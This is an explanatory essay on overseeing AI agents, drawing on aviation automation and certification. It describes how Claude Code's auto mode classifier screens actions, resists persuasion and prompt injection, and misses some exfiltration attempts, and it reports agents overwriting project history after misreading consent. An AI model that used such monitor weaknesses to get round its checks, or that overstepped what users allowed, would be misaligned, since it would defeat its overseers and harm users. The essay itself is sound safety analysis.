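This division is possible only if the software records what the prompt displayed, which warnings the user received and how many other requests were waiting. If the only surviving evidence is that someone clicked "approve," investigators will probably blame that person. Designers also have to decide who can see the record, because a log that only the developer can read won't help a user who wants to dispute the blame.

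## Should checking move from the person to automatic review or certification?

A good record can show that an overseer had no real chance of catching an error, but it doesn't prevent the error. If people can't reliably keep watch, designers can help them watch better, have software check each action, or have someone approve the system before anyone uses it. Aviation does all three. Airlines train crews in simulators, manufacturers fit aircraft with automatic warnings and limits, and regulators certify each aircraft type.

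### Helping the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues sort the ways to support people who oversee agents into six groups:

- Strategic friction makes people think before they approve. The software might ask users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or ask at a risky moment what assumption their approval rests on.
- Decision design saves people's attention for decisions that need it. Developers limit what the agent may do without approval, group related changes so that a person can review them together, and let software check anything that doesn't take judgment.
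- Behavioral monitoring measures how well people are checking. One warning sign is review time that doesn't grow as the agent's work gets more complex.
- Training and exercises include regularly doing the job without AI, learning which errors to expect and learning to notice one's own lapses.
- Workload and scheduling covers enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running work.
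- Role design gives the job to someone who is able to do it and has a reason to do it well. The overseer shouldn't benefit from approving the output, and the employer shouldn't reward sheer volume.

The last group conflicts with how most people use agents, because the user is usually also the overseer and saves time by approving. Separating the roles of user and overseer would take a second person.

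Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, are a form of behavioral monitoring. They resemble the faults instructors inject into simulator sessions, except that the reviewer meets them during real work. In the NASA paper *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) had already asked whether artificial signals would make pilots better or worse at monitoring.

Suppose a company plants an error in one of every 50 permission prompts, so that a reviewer who answers 500 prompts a week sees ten planted errors. As in Anthropic's experiment, approving an altered prompt does no harm, but here the software then tells the reviewer that it was a test. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors has about a 1% chance of missing four or more in a week, while one who does as badly as Anthropic's testers will almost certainly miss at least four. The company could treat four misses in a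 week as a reason for a break, a change of task or retraining, which are the responses Mitchell and colleagues suggest.

Telling a good reviewer from an excellent one takes longer. A reviewer would have to catch 29 planted errors in a row, which would take about three weeks, to show with 95% confidence that they catch more than 90% of errors.

The test also covers only the errors that somebody thought to plant. Making up a plausible mistake in a tax return takes an accountant, though anyone can make up an obviously destructive command. Reviewers may learn to recognize the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance and an employer could use the results in performance reviews.

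The biggest obstacle is probably that users dislike friction. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people like systems less when those systems reduce over-reliance. Home users could turn off the tests, just as they can turn off permission prompts.

Mitchell and colleagues take most of their inventory from earlier research and add a few proposals of their own, but they don't test any of it on people who oversee agents. Some reasonable ideas will probably fail, just as adding a second person made no difference in Skitka's experiment. The most promising items may be those that don't rely on a tired person's judgment, such as fixed breaks and planted errors.

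### Letting software check each action

Claude Code's auto mode hands most approvals to software. Anthropic describes what happens when the agent wants to do something:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that fit a narrow rule set by the user, such as permission to run a code formatter. Auto mode sets aside broad rules that would let the agent run almost any command.
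2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control, which keeps a history of changes.
3. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. Its fast first stage gives only a yes or a no, and leans toward blocking.
4. If the first stage objects, a second stage reasons about the action and makes the final decision.
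5. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent receives the reason, along with an instruction to find a safer method and not to work around the block.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running without an interface, so that there is nobody to ask, the process ends.

The second stage makes the system much less annoying but also less safe. In the earlier version, it cut the share of ordinary actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

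The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent reads. Withholding the explanations keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to approve something, as it might persuade a tired user. Withholding the file and web page contents protects the classifier from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in that material. A separate check scans the contents and warns the agent if they look suspicious.

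The classifier should never approve some actions, even if the user asks for them. The main example is sending private code or passwords to an outside service. To do this, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. But the ban works only if the classifier detects what the agent is doing, and the earlier version missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. A sandbox with no network connection would give stronger protection, but Anthropic notes that sandboxes have to be configured for each new capability and that many tasks need the network.

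### How good is the evidence for automatic review?

Automatic review has more direct evidence behind it than most ways of supporting overseers. The strongest evidence is the experiment with 1,053 testers. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because an AI model did the grading.

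Outside testers have looked for weaknesses too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried prompt injection, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models it tested in auto mode. But the classifier accounts for little of this result, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models when they ran with no permission checks.

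A classifier might also make the same mistakes as the agent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and both the agent and the classifier wrongly took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier in that version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family as the agent.

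The classifier missed real overreach about three times as often as it missed artificial attempts to send data out. This could be because the classifier and the agent have similar weaknesses, but real requests may also be more ambiguous. A better test would give one agent's real mistakes to classifiers from several developers and compare what each missed.

Another objection is that automatic review pushes people further out of the work. Claude Code returns to manual approval just after the agent has repeatedly tried something risky, when the user may have been away for hours. This is the sudden takeover that worried Bainbridge, though it is much less dangerous here because the agent can wait for an answer. Users also lose little useful checking, since they were approving nearly every command anyway. It would be worse if they also stopped reading plans and finished work, because the classifier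 looks for dangerous actions and lets ordinary mistakes in the project's code through. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Envelope protection and computers that watch pilots

Envelope protection is the closest equivalent in an aircraft to auto mode's blocks, and Airbus and Boeing designed it differently. In normal operation, an Airbus A320 won't bank beyond 67 degrees, however far the pilot pushes the stick. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel starts to resist at about 35 degrees, but the pilot can bank further by pushing harder. The Airbus design lets a pilot in an emergency pull as hard as possible without judging where the limit is. The Boeing design leaves the final decision to the pilot, in case of an emergency that the engineers didn't foresee.

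Billings argued that pilots should be able to override limits, but this argument is weaker for limits on an AI agent. Envelope protection restricts the person in command, while auto mode restricts the agent and still lets the user run a blocked command themselves. A strict limit on an agent therefore takes away very little human authority and is easier to justify than a strict limit on a pilot.

The technical comparison is less favorable to auto mode, because its classifier has to interpret what a user meant, while envelope protection compares measurements such as speed and bank angle with limits that engineers chose. Even those limits fail when the measurements do, as happened on Air France 447.

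Wiener and Curry described another precedent, in which a computer monitors a pilot who is flying by hand. This is possible because they treated control and monitoring as separate kinds of automation. The ground-proximity warning system, for example, sounds an alarm when an aircraft is dangerously close to terrain. The U.S. Congress made it compulsory in 1974, and crashes into terrain fell dramatically, although pilots complained about frequent false alarms.

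The alarm works even when the pilot's attention has lapsed, which is encouraging for automatic review. But the pilot is still flying the plane. In auto mode, the agent does the work and the classifier checks it, so the user does neither.

Automatic protection can also cause accidents. In 1979, a twin-propeller airliner had a device meant to detect engine failure, which designers had fitted to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine. Just after the plane left Los Angeles, a broken hose in the device caused it to shut off the thrust from the right propeller, although the right engine was fine. The crew then shut down the left engine, the only one still driving the plane. The plane came down in the Pacific, and people died.

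The machine and the crew can also work against each other. FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) opens with the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300-600 at Nagoya, Japan, which killed 264 people. Conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot contributed to the crash. A coding agent rarely faces anything comparable, because after a mistaken block it usually needs only one more attempt. The danger would be greater if the agent were blocked during a task that it can't safely leave unfinished, such as moving a live database.

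### How regulators approve aircraft software

Certification moves the checking to an earlier time, when nobody is in a hurry. Engineers first work out what would happen if a function failed. The severity of that failure determines the function's design assurance level, from A (could be catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). The regulator wants more evidence for higher levels. The engineers then turn the requirements for the aircraft into requirements for each system, each component and finally the code. They must be able to trace each requirement to the one above it, and they test the code first, then the components, the systems and the whole aircraft.

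Learned components break this chain. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a 2024 plan from the American regulator, the FAA, gives the example of a neural network with thousands of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can trace an individual weight back to a requirement for the aircraft. A safety analysis also normally lists the ways a component could go wrong, which may be impossible for the network.

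Some standard tests also become meaningless for neural networks. Software engineers measure how much of a program's code their tests have run, because untested code could hide a fault. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input uses all of a neural network to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

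### What Europe and the United States propose

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general rules first. Its main idea is learning assurance, which means showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the training process, and that the resulting model performs well enough on new data. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, this involves:

- documenting where the data came from and whether it covers the conditions in which the system will operate
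- testing the model on separate data, including unusual and difficult cases
- estimating how far its performance could fall on inputs it has never seen
- showing that the model on the aircraft behaves like the one that the developers tested
- giving engineers and pilots the explanations that each of them needs
- recording data for monitoring and accident investigation

EASA (2026) also sorts systems by people's role. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 it makes decisions or acts under human oversight, and at level 3 it operates with little or no real-time human intervention. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed requirements for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply these requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June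 2026 the agency published draft guidance (EASA, 2026) that covers level 3 for the first time, along with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

The FAA is starting with individual projects. It wants to use existing rules wherever they work and gain experience with low-risk systems. Its roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Developers can test a learned system before release, but have to provide new evidence for each update. The FAA treats the approval of learning systems as a research topic.

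The FAA also rejects describing AI as a teammate. According to the roadmap, an AI "cannot be a copilot" because it can't be accountable for anything. When automation takes over a task from a person, responsibility shifts to the designer unless the law puts it elsewhere. This is quite different from the oversight rules that hold an operator responsible for a machine's mistakes.

One of the FAA's first cases was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose it because a failure would do little harm, which put it at level D. The company described the network's purpose, operating conditions, training data and test results, and agreed with the FAA on how this evidence could meet the existing rules. Cofer, who works for Collins, and his coauthors present the trial as a sign that the process can work. It is a very modest precedent because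 the pilot can ignore the advice.

No agreed method exists for approving learned components for the most critical jobs. European and American standards bodies are writing a joint standard, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first version will cover only levels C and D, which exclude those jobs. They expected it in mid-2026, but the *WG 114* project page of EUROCAE, the European body, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The FAA has also objected that the standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and not enough on how the finished model performs.

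### Could anyone certify an agent?

Aviation regulators are struggling to certify neural networks that do only one narrow job and don't change in service. A general-purpose agent is harder to certify because it does many jobs and can change in service. Cummings's proposal to certify autonomous weapons faces a similar difficulty.

Statistical testing could fill part of the gap. To show with 95% confidence that an agent does something dangerous in fewer than one task in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 tasks without a dangerous action. Testing an aircraft this way would be slow, but a developer can run many copies of an agent at once. If each task takes three hours, 1,000 copies could finish in less than four days, and the developer could repeat the test for every new model.

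Choosing the tasks is harder, because the result applies only to work that resembles the test, and customers will keep inventing new uses. Somebody also has to recognize every dangerous action in 30,000 records, which probably means relying on a classifier that may miss the same dangers as the agent. So this kind of approval makes most sense for a narrow use, such as an agent that handles refunds for one shop through a fixed set of tools.

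The limits around an agent may be easier to certify than the agent itself. A sandbox, a spending cap or a rule that keeps a program out of a live database is ordinary software, so engineers can write down what it should do and test whether it does. Aviation researchers are considering a similar method called run-time assurance, in which a simpler system monitors a learned component and takes over if that component leaves safe bounds. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report on a three-year American project, examines this method but concludes that certification still needs significant advances. An agent is often easier to contain than an aircraft because stopping it can be the safe response.

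EASA's approach may also let an organization use a tool without qualifying it if someone fully and independently verifies the tool's output. The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem worked like this.

On this evidence, software should take over the routine approval of individual commands, at least where mistakes are easy to undo. People should use the time this saves to review plans and finished work and to decide what the agent may access. Fixed limits should apply to the few irreversible actions, because both people and classifiers will sometimes approve one by mistake.

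Where a person still has to catch errors, a regulator could ask for proof that people can catch them. EASA already suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. To test this for an AI agent, the developer would give the product to ordinary users, plant errors in some of the prompts and count how many the users caught. A product that relied on its users to stop dangerous commands would fail if they caught only 14% of them.
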